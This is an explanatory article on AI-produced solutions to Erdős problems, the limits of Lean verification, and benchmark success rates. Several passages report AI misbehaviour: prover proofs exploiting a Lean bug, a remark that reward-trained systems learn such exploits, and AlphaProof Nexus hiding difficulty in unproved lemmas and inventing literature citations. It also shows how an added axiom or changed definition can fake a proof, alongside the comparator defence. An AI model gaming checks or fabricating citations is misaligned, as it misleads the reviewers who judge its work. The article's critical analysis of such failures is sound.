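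The total must be smaller if every number in the set is large. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the maximum then falls towards 1. Certain primitive sets have totals arbitrarily close to 1, so the limit cannot be lower. Lichtman had shown that the limit was at most about 1.399, but he could not lower that bound to 1.

Liam Price, who had also worked on #728, did not know this history. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics, and was trying Erdős problems on ChatGPT one Monday afternoon in April 2026. *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a forum thread started by the user pr337h4m, reproduces his prompt, which contained no mathematical hint beyond the problem itself and its general area. Price told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet, asked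 for a full proof or disproof, and warned that the argument might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". The model worked on the problem for 80 minutes.

Price sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, who realised it was important and alerted experts. Lichtman found the raw text "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. The argument was still correct, and in *Erdős Problem #1196* Bloom credits the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, "prompted by Price".

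The idea is to take a random walk that starts at a large whole number and repeatedly divides by a randomly chosen factor until it reaches 1. Each number on the way divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk visits each number n with a chance of about 1/(n log n), then Erdős's total is also at most about 1, which is the conjecture.

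The most important part of the walk is the rule for choosing its factors, which GPT-5.4 Pro found. Each step divides n by a power of a prime p, with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, the walk divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 4 with probability 28% and by 3 with probability 44%. These probabilities add up to 100% because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, and the same is true for every whole number above 1. The rule uses the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists have known for more than a century.

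Earlier mathematicians had in effect used a different walk, without describing it as one. It always divides by the largest prime factor, so it goes from 12 to 4 to 2 to 1. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Tao, 2026) explains that this walk favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. The simplest version of the argument loses a factor of about 1.78 because of this bias, and Lichtman's 1.399 improved on that. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem had "made a slight wrong turn at move one".

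The published summary of GPT-5.4 Pro's reasoning doesn't help much in judging whether its success was luck, because the von Mangoldt function never appears in it. The discussion below Bloom's entry has better evidence. After Price's success, Arb Research ran the same model on the problem ten more times and asked it not to search the internet. Eight runs produced claimed proofs, and a participant who skimmed them found that nearly all used some kind of random chain of divisors. None of them made the von Mangoldt rule prominent, however. The model therefore seems to find the general approach readily, while the particular form it took in Price's run may have owed more to chance.

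Once there was a correct proof, eight people, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao, Li and Tang, worked to understand the method and see what else it could do. Their paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), uses the method to settle several other questions and to give shorter proofs of some known theorems. It also describes how AI contributed to each of the main new proofs.

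| Result | Status beforehand | AI's part in the initial proof |
|---|---|---|
| #1196: the maximum falls towards 1 for large numbers | Open | An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| #1217: a sufficiently dense set contains a long chain in which each number divides the next | Open | A similar autonomous run |
| #164: no primitive set has a larger total than the primes | Lichtman proved it in 2022 | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted, while people supplied the walk and suggested two key lemmas |
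| A corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, about numbers built from odd primes | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| Among primitive sets of even numbers, the set containing only 2 has the largest total | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted |

People wrote and reviewed the final versions of all these proofs, sometimes starting from what the AI had produced. Math Inc., an AI company, used its system Gauss to formalize the proof of #1196 in Lean, and Boris Alexeev used OpenAI's Codex to formalize the proof of #164.

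It is unclear exactly what Sun's organisers rewarded. Li and Tang are among the eight authors, but van Doorn is not. Price is also an author and has an obvious claim to credit for the solution, but he was not one of the October recipients. He may not have applied. According to the published record, Price's prompt led to the first proof and Math Inc. produced the Lean version. Li and Tang's contribution, shared with the other authors, was to explain and extend the method.

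### The other four problems

Tang's work on #1044 is a new solution, and it predates the prize by at least eight months. The problem concerns points placed inside or on a circle of radius 1, and the region made up of every location whose distances to those points multiply to less than 1. This region may fall into several pieces, and the goal is to find how short the longest boundary of any piece can be. With one point, the region is a disc with a boundary of about 6.28. With two points at opposite ends of the circle, it becomes two loops of about 3.71 each. Points spaced evenly around the circle produce thin petals that meet at the centre, and their boundaries shrink to about 2.29 for ten points and 2.03 for a hundred. A January 2026 copy of the database entry, *Problem #1044*, credits Tang with proving that 2 is the limit. Tang also suggested that even spacing is the best arrangement for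 any fixed number of points, and proved this for one and two. The entry doesn't mention AI, but that doesn't rule out that he used it.

For #369, #457 and #469, it is unclear whether the organisers honoured new solutions, Lean proofs of known results, or some of each. The answer affects how they should divide the money.

Problem #369 asks for runs of consecutive numbers that have only small prime factors. For example, the prime factors of 48, 49 and 50 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none exceeds the square root of the number it divides. The problem asks whether there are runs of any length with even smaller prime factors, for instance below the tenth or hundredth root. How hard this is depends on the exact wording. If the prime factors only have to be small compared with some large number n, and the run can lie anywhere up to n, then 1, 2, 3 and so on is a solution. If they must be small compared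 with the number they divide, Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley proved in the 1990s that infinitely many such runs exist, so a Lean proof of that version would formalize a known theorem. Their theorem doesn't settle whether there is such a run between n/2 and n for *every* sufficiently large n, so a proof of that version would be a new result.

Problem #457 concerns which primes divide at least one of the roughly log n consecutive numbers just after n. Small primes always do, since any ten consecutive numbers include multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7. Larger primes can be covered by choosing n carefully. If n is 46,188, then log n is about 10.7, and the next number, 46,189, is 11 × 13 × 17 × 19. The ten numbers after n therefore include a multiple of every prime up to 2 log n, which is about 21.5. The same method works for larger n, because the primes between log n and 2 log n multiply to roughly n.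 The problem is whether the factor of 2 can be replaced by a fixed larger number, such as 2.01, for infinitely many n. Including the extra primes in this construction would make the product too large, so a positive answer needs another idea.

Problem #469 is about numbers that equal a sum of some of their own smaller divisors, using each divisor at most once. Examples are 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, 12 = 2 + 4 + 6 and 20 = 1 + 4 + 5 + 10. The problem includes only numbers with no smaller divisor that has the same property, so 12 is excluded because 6 divides it. The first four numbers that remain are 6, 20, 28 and 88. The question is whether the sum of the reciprocals, 1/6 + 1/20 + 1/28 + 1/88 and so on, is finite.

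#469 is connected to #1196 because no member of this special class divides another, which makes the class a primitive set. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/(n log n) is finite for every primitive set of numbers above 1. That isn't enough for #469, which concerns the sum of 1/n, where all but the first few terms are considerably larger. The primes are also a primitive set, and their reciprocals add up to infinity, so a solution also has to use something about sums of divisors.

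### Which tasks went to AI?

Tao distinguishes between generating, verifying and digesting a proof. He uses "digesting" to mean turning the proof into a coherent account that relates it to earlier work and possible future directions. He writes that AI made generation and verification extremely fast for #1196, but that digestion remained slow and needed experts. The same is broadly true of #650. ChatGPT generated the proof, Aristotle verified it, and the authors then had to work out what Aristotle had done.

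The roles of people and AI overlapped. People provided essential ideas for the new proof of #164, and AI helped digest the results. Alexeev and colleagues used ChatGPT to search the literature, make images and proofread. Five remarks in their paper grew out of its suggestions, though they discarded several others. People seem to have decided what was worth pursuing and what belonged in the final account, even where an AI system supplied much of the material.

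People also chose the problems, sometimes with very little thought. Price was working through Erdős problems to see what would happen. His most useful decision may have been to send the output to Barreto, who could recognise its importance. Otherwise, a correct but badly written proof might have gone unread for some time.

The first proof of Erdős problem #1196 took one prompt and 80 minutes. Eight people then spent weeks making sense of it. When they released their paper in May, Tao still called it a work in progress. The prize's usual 70/30 split has no separate share for making sense of a proof.

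## What does a computer-checked proof leave unchecked?

On 12 November 2026, four days before Sun's office named its latest recipients, the Xena Project, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. The post lists four questions to ask when someone claims that a theorem has a Lean proof, especially if an AI system wrote the code. Does the formal statement match the original one? Does the code compile? Does the proof use only the axioms it should? Does a second, independent kernel also accept it?

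Computers can answer the last three questions, but the first usually needs a human reader. An organisation that pays for new results also has to ask whether somebody had already published the result, who found it and how much it matters. Lean can't determine any of these.

### Errors in the formal statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Xena post gives a Lean version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice the mistake. But in a contest that also accepted disproofs, someone could "refute" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line.

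Other slips make a statement too easy. If no object can satisfy a theorem's assumptions, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. For example, it is true that every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than 100, because there are no such numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a real case from a collection of combinatorics problems. The formal statement assumed that a repeating sequence had no period shorter than N, but it counted 0 as a possible period, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps. No sequence could meet the assumption, so a prover could prove the statement without doing any combinatorics.

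Lean's arithmetic can also cause mistakes. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 statements in all. They found 398 faults that a computer could confirm, such as statements with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. Many of the variants overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate. Automatic checks also miss statements that are sensible but differ from the intended problem.

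Sometimes a problem's original wording allows several formal statements with different answers. Part of Erdős Problem #741 depends on the "density" of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never approaches a single value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use an upper density and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that DeepMind's system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remained open.

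A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena post, 290 results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a Lean file attached could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper's main result.

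### What did Aristotle prove in #124?

Problem #124 starts with a set of whole numbers called bases, each at least 3. Take 3, 4 and 7, and list the powers of each:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, …

One may add any entries from these lists, using each at most once, as in 20 = 16 + 3 + 1. Erdős asked whether one can make every sufficiently large whole number this way whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

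The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Merging the lists in order of size gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Suppose the entries so far add up to T and can make every number from 0 to T. If the next entry, x, is at most T + 1, then adding x to each of those numbers gives everything from x to x + T, leaving no gap. So it is enough to show that x is never larger than T + 1.

For each base d, the entries used so far are 1, d, d² and so on up to some power, and they add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the first power not yet used. Since x is the smallest unused entry, dᵐ is at least x, so base d contributes at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 over all the bases, so T is at least x − 1, as required.

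This argument depends on the 1s at the start of the lists. In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question that leaves out the 1s, or any fixed number of the smallest powers of each base. Without the 1s, the merged list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum gives 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. One must then prove that such gaps eventually stop. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li did so for 3, 4 and 7, but not in general. They also required the bases to have no common factor because, without the 1s, even bases, for example, would give only even totals.

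Erdős repeated the question in two problem collections in 1997 without mentioning common factors. A copy of the database entry, *Open-access mathematical research insights*, notes that it is unclear whether he meant to allow the 1s. If he did, he was asking the easy question; otherwise, he left out a condition the problem needs.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the formal statement of #124 to Aristotle, which proved the version with the 1s. The news reached the Lean community on 30 November. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked for somebody who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement and for somebody to search the literature "before everyone goes crazy". About two and a half hours later, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place.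 But he added that it was the easier of two versions, roughly at mathematics competition level, and that the solution didn't seem to address the harder one. He hadn't tried the problem before putting it on the site. He also speculated that Erdős had miswritten the question in 1997, though he found it odd that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy argument.

The Lean statement contained a separate mistake, an unintended extra assumption. *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the mistake was harmless. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives the two versions of the problem as separate theorems. If a prize had offered money for "#124", its organizers would have had to decide which version they were paying for, and calling it a 30-year-old open problem would have made the question Aristotle answered sound much harder than it was.

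### How often are formal statements wrong?

The statement of #124 came from the Formal Conjectures library, which is the best place to look for an error rate. The library opened to the public in May 2025 and has grown to 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems, 2,923 are solved problems and 2,994 are supporting facts. Erdős problems account for 3,424 of the statements, including 827 open ones. One problem can have several statements, such as separate ones for special cases.

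To catch misformalizations, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every new statement in the library. Contributors who add a new definition are encouraged to prove simple facts about it, so that a bad definition fails on an easy example. DeepMind's AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the library. When it succeeds on an open problem, a person checks the result and usually finds a mistake in the formal statement. Anyone can propose a correction.

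The contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far:

| Kind of error | Example | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation, such as a missing condition | #944: the statement fixed a graph's vertices in advance instead of letting the solver choose them | 140 |
| Overlooked feature of Lean | A limit on growth had to hold even at n = 0 | 103 |
| Unwritten convention in the source | A question meant for large N covered every N | 23 |
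| Copying error in the literature | #918: a 1969 paper dropped the words "at most" from the 1968 version | 15 |
| Misread Lean notation | #1054: a bracket was in the wrong place | 9 |
| Mathematical mistake in the source | #728 | 1 |

About one error in seven therefore began in the source, not the Lean code. Bloom's website now includes some of the corrections. For example, attempts to formalize #978 led to several extra conditions in the problem's informal statement.

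DeepMind's researchers and their colleagues also audited a fixed sample of 100 statements and found that at least 14 were unfaithful to the original problems. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. Proving a weaker statement could earn someone undeserved credit.

The three-in-a-hundred error rate comes from a sample with no open problems. Half of the sample was solved research problems and the rest was simpler material. Errors may be more common in open problems, because nobody has a proof that would expose them. More importantly, a system that tries every open problem is most likely to succeed on the ones that somebody accidentally made easy. If 3% of the 827 open Erdős statements were too weak, that would be about 25 statements, and they could make up a large share of the first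 "solutions".

### Added axioms and altered definitions

Even if the formal statement is right, a Lean file can appear to prove it without doing so. The crudest method takes two lines:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The first line assumes the Riemann hypothesis and the second cites the assumption. Lean accepts this because mathematicians sometimes have good reasons to add an axiom. The command `#print axioms solved` would list the assumption.

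A changed definition is harder to notice. A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and nobody knew for centuries whether an odd one exists. If a file's definition of "perfect" also required the number to be even, a one-line proof could show that there are no odd perfect numbers. The final theorem would look right and need no extra axioms.

Software bugs can have similar effects. In versions of Lean before 4.20, the command `apply?` could report success even though the kernel had never checked the finished theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. A system rewarded in training for every accepted proof may learn to exploit such a bug even if nobody intended it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore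 groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends a program called comparator for both.

Comparator works with two files. One is a trusted file with the correct statement and `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other is the submission. Adamczewski and Bloom, who used comparator for Epoch AI's test, explain that it compiles each file in isolation and accepts the submission only if:

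- its theorem is identical to the trusted one
- every definition that the theorem depends on is also identical
- the proof uses only the permitted axioms
- the whole proof passes the kernel again from scratch.

The second condition would catch the altered definition of a perfect number. The last condition is necessary because a submission could switch on a Lean setting that skips the kernel. *Lean Eval*, a public contest from Lean's developers, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution.

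Users still have to trust comparator, its isolated environment and the kernel. The Xena post recommends a second kernel because kernels can have bugs, and it links to an August 2026 account of one in Lean. Users also have to trust that the statement in the first file is the intended one. Comparator would have accepted Aristotle's proof of the easy version of #124, because the first file would have contained that version.

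Running the checks can itself be difficult. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena post's writer ran out of memory trying to compile them and refused to vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis are presumably at least as demanding.

*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applies the Xena post's four questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted the proofs in all 26 files, but the newest version of Lean could no longer compile two of them, and thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

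### Results that were already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on the social network X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which his website still listed as open because he hadn't known about them. Weil deleted the post.

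The searches saved mathematicians from wasting time on those ten problems. But Lean wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because comparator would have accepted formalized versions of the old proofs exactly as it accepts new ones. For Sun's prize, someone who submitted a formalized old proof might deserve the formalization share but would have no claim to the solution share.

Forgotten solutions aren't especially rare. The Formal Conjectures library fixed a set of 100 open statements for comparing AI systems, and 17 have since moved to the solved category. In three of those cases, someone discovered that the literature already contained a solution.

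Deciding what counts as new is harder when a model was trained on much of the literature. It might reproduce a known proof or combine known methods in a way nobody had tried. Adamczewski and Bloom treat these as two ends of a spectrum and say a particular solution can be hard to place on it. For example, Bloom suspected that the easy version of #124 had once appeared in a competition, with no mention of Erdős. If so, the solution may have been in Aristotle's training data.

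### Credit and importance

Three descriptions of the #124 proof assign credit differently, and nothing in the Lean code could show which is fairest. The first message in the Zulip discussion credits Aristotle with proving it "all by itself". The database entry credits Aristotle, "thanks to Alexeev", while Google DeepMind's page credits Alexeev, "using Aristotle".

OpenAI listed itself as the only author of its 722 papers. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that it is highly unusual for a company to be the author of a mathematics paper. Anyone dividing prize money by contribution would need to know what the people at the company did.

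Lean also can't measure a result's importance. Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved are obscure, and that their solutions slightly modify well-known techniques. But he calls the solutions to #90 (the unit distance problem), #146 and #183 a watershed, because mathematicians had written many papers about those problems. Lean will even accept a correct proof of an empty answer. For example, if a problem asks which numbers have a certain property, a solver can answer "the numbers with that property". The *Formal Conjectures* documentation warns about this and leaves it to people to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

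### Are these gaps a good reason to distrust Lean proofs?

Nearly all of these problems also affect ordinary proofs. A mathematician can misread a question, overlook an old paper or take too much credit with or without Lean. Readers of an ordinary proof also have to check every step of the argument. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

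The remaining checks can also be quick. Bloom could put the #124 result in context within hours because the question was short and the formal statement was public. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI system writes all their Lean code.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, are more pessimistic. They prove that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than any standard uncomputable problem, such as predicting whether a program will ever stop. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match its written proof.

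This is a good reason not to trust the written proof just because a Lean version exists, as the faulty draft for #650 also showed, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the theorem. Apart from technical changes, the statement that OpenAI's Lean code proves is one Formal Conjectures had already published, so OpenAI couldn't have adjusted the question to suit its answer. A few experts can check that one formal statement by reading it and arguing about it, without an algorithm that can interpret all of mathematics.

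The risk that a formal statement doesn't match the original problem depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of AI systems on conjectures about number sequences, rates this risk as relatively low for its problems because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Many Erdős problems are similar. Their formal statements can also use definitions from Mathlib, which has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). A serious mistake in a basic definition, such as that of a prime number, would probably have broken many of those theorems by now.

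The problem is much worse in fields that Mathlib doesn't yet cover. The Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

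## How often does AI solve Erdős problems when failures are counted?

The Justin Sun Prize publishes results that somebody has already proved. Nobody has to tell the organisers when an AI system runs for days on a problem and finds nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each give a chatbot one open problem that it has a 1% chance of solving. About ten will have a proof to announce, and their announcements will look the same as if the chatbot had solved ten problems out of ten.

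Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his public lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, writes that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled experiments. He names four shortcomings:

- People announce successes but not failures.
- They often keep the cost to themselves, including the number of attempts and the computing power.
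- They don't say how much humans guided the AI.
- They leave it unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth: people rarely try different AI models on the same problems. When a new model solves an old problem, nobody knows whether last year's model could have solved it.

Since May 2026, a few projects have published the number of problems they tried as well as the number they solved.

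### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 hard problems

Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős to address these objections. Bloom went through the 652 problems open in August 2026 and picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. If a human had solved any of them, the solution would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

The test has 68 conjectures, which cover 65 numbered problems. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, appears three times. It asks how many colours the plane needs so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the test has a separate conjecture for each number, which the AI can prove or disprove.

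Every model works under the same conditions. It gets a computing environment with no internet access, where it can run commands, write files, keep notes and give subtasks to other AI agents. The environment contains Lean, Mathlib, algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A tool shows the model how much time and money it has left. When the model submits a proof, a program called comparator checks it in a separate environment that the model can't access. Each conjecture gets one attempt, which ends when a proof or disproof passes the check, when the model has spent $300, or after 72 hours of working time.

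Epoch AI published results for five models in September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

Astra's score had to be corrected because the model had run with nearly twice the intended budget. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded a third solution, a disproof of #1, because its cost of $405 was over the limit. A slightly higher limit would have given Astra a score of 4%.

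Epoch AI also ran Astra on the same problems many more times, with larger budgets and different settings. These runs don't count towards the score, but they are more informative about what the score means. Astra solved five problems at least once. (In the table, a network is a set of points with links between some of them, which mathematicians call a graph.)

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
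|---|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if deleting very few links makes any finite part of it two-colourable? | Not if the number of deleted links grows slowly enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Take all the sums of two different members of a set of n numbers. Must the number of primes dividing at least one of these sums grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
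| #1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Must a network contain every tree with k points if its points have more than k − 2 links on average? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern that networks of n points can avoid only if they have at most about n^α links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

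Astra solved #74 and #126 every time, always for less than $300, while each success on the other three cost more than that. If Epoch AI repeated the official run, it would probably get two solutions again. Astra made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five on each, and solved none of them. It can reliably solve a couple of the problems, can sometimes solve a few more at a higher price, and seems to be nowhere near solving most of the list, so its 3% score isn't its chance of solving any given problem.

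The solutions are serious mathematics. Erdős called #1, which dates from 1931, when he was 18, "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 meets this condition, and its largest number is half of 2⁴. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works and has a slightly smaller maximum. For larger sets, mathematicians had got the maximum down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this percentage could not keep falling towards 0%, but Astra proved that it can.

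Problem #548 is a conjecture from 1962 about trees, which are connected networks without loops. It states that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. Astra's proof adds up, over every possible ordering of the network's points, the number of points linked to the first one. Each link adds 2(n − 1)! to the total, so m links give 2m(n − 1)!. The proof shows by induction that if the network lacks some tree with k points, this total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links must contain every tree with k points. Bloom calls this proof surprisingly short and elegant. He thinks the proof of #571 is the most difficult of the five, and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

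At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000. Across all attempts, including the less efficient extra runs, Epoch AI used more than $220,000 of computing for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Either amount seems modest for a result that would make a good paper.

In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on problems like these as "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list (25%) had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The 25% includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it isn't a score for any one model. But it may be the best single measure of recent progress, since Bloom fixed the list before he knew which problems would be solved.

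### AlphaProof Nexus: 353 statements from a library

A few months earlier, Google DeepMind had tested its AlphaProof Nexus system on a broader set of problems, all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures library. The system solved nine, or 2.5%. The study came out in May 2026, and *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想* (张, 2026) reports that the journal Science published it in October.

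According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine formal statements belong to seven numbered problems, and the system clearly resolved four of these problems (#26, #125, #152 and #846). The database now marks #741 as solved too, although that depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The system settled two of the three parts of #12 and proved only a variant of #138, so both problems remained open.

A run begins with a Lean file that contains the problem's statement and the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. Markers in the file show which lines the AI may change, so it can't alter the statement. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* illustrates the rest of the process with Erdős problem #125. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and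 so on). The question is whether the set of all such sums has positive lower density among the whole numbers.

In the example run, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed that the answer was no and outlined a proof with gaps. It passed the gaps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system that specialises in proving statements in Lean. AlphaProof filled the easy ones but failed on the one containing most of the difficulty. Gemini broke that gap into smaller steps, such as finding a power of 3 very close to a power of 4 and showing that the sums leave large holes at that scale. After several more revisions, AlphaProof filled every gap.

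The full system runs several of these searches at once and lets them share their outlines. Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so it can't show which of two unfinished attempts is closer to success. A cheaper language model therefore compares the outlines in pairs and gives each one an Elo rating, like a chess player's. Higher-rated outlines are more likely to become the starting point for further work. The researchers stopped the search if it had found nothing after 3,000 rounds.

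In a sample of the failures, the system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even when the prompt explicitly told it not to. In other cases, it left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature, though no such result existed. A reader of an ordinary proof might have accepted the invented citation, but in Lean the lemma still contained a `sorry`, so these attempts counted as failures.

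The simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini just writes Lean code and reads the error messages, also solved all nine statements when the researchers ran it 100 times on each. It was cheaper than the full system on most statements, but two to five times as expensive on #125 and #138. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models, the simple version solved nothing. The successes therefore seem to come mostly from the language model and Lean's feedback, not from the full system's other components.

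The researchers tested the simple version only on the nine statements that the full system had already solved, so nine out of nine is not its overall success rate. It might have failed on all 344 others or solved a few that the full system missed.

The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per problem also leaves out the failures. If each of the 353 runs had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each solved statement. The real figure could well be higher, since failed runs continued to the 3,000-round limit.

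The same system did much better on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number sequences. It proved 44 of 492, or 9%. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean, so the researchers first made the system prove that each definition produced the right opening terms of its sequence. They counted only proofs that a human reviewer found to be new and correctly stated.

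### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The success rate is therefore roughly 9% if each group counts as one success.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so there was apparently little human guidance. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, OpenAI estimated that a result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. That is far less than the millions of dollars the company spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, but it is hard to compare with Epoch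 AI's $300. The estimate also excludes the computing spent on the roughly 3,600 problems that led to no published result.

The 9% is also generous because OpenAI counted progress on a problem as well as complete solutions. Some of the papers have no Lean code, and OpenAI warned that these might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers affected by a sign error within a day of releasing them. Even if each of the three was the only paper in its group, removing them would leave the rate at about 9%.

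### Can the rates be compared?

The projects chose and counted their problems too differently for these figures to show that OpenAI's unreleased model is three times as good as GPT-6 Astra or AlphaProof Nexus.

| Test | What the AI attempted | Successes | Rate | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as important and hard | 2 | 3% | Complete Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 |
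| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | All 353 statements then in the library, including variants and parts of problems | 9 | 2.5% | Complete Lean proof or disproof within 3,000 rounds |
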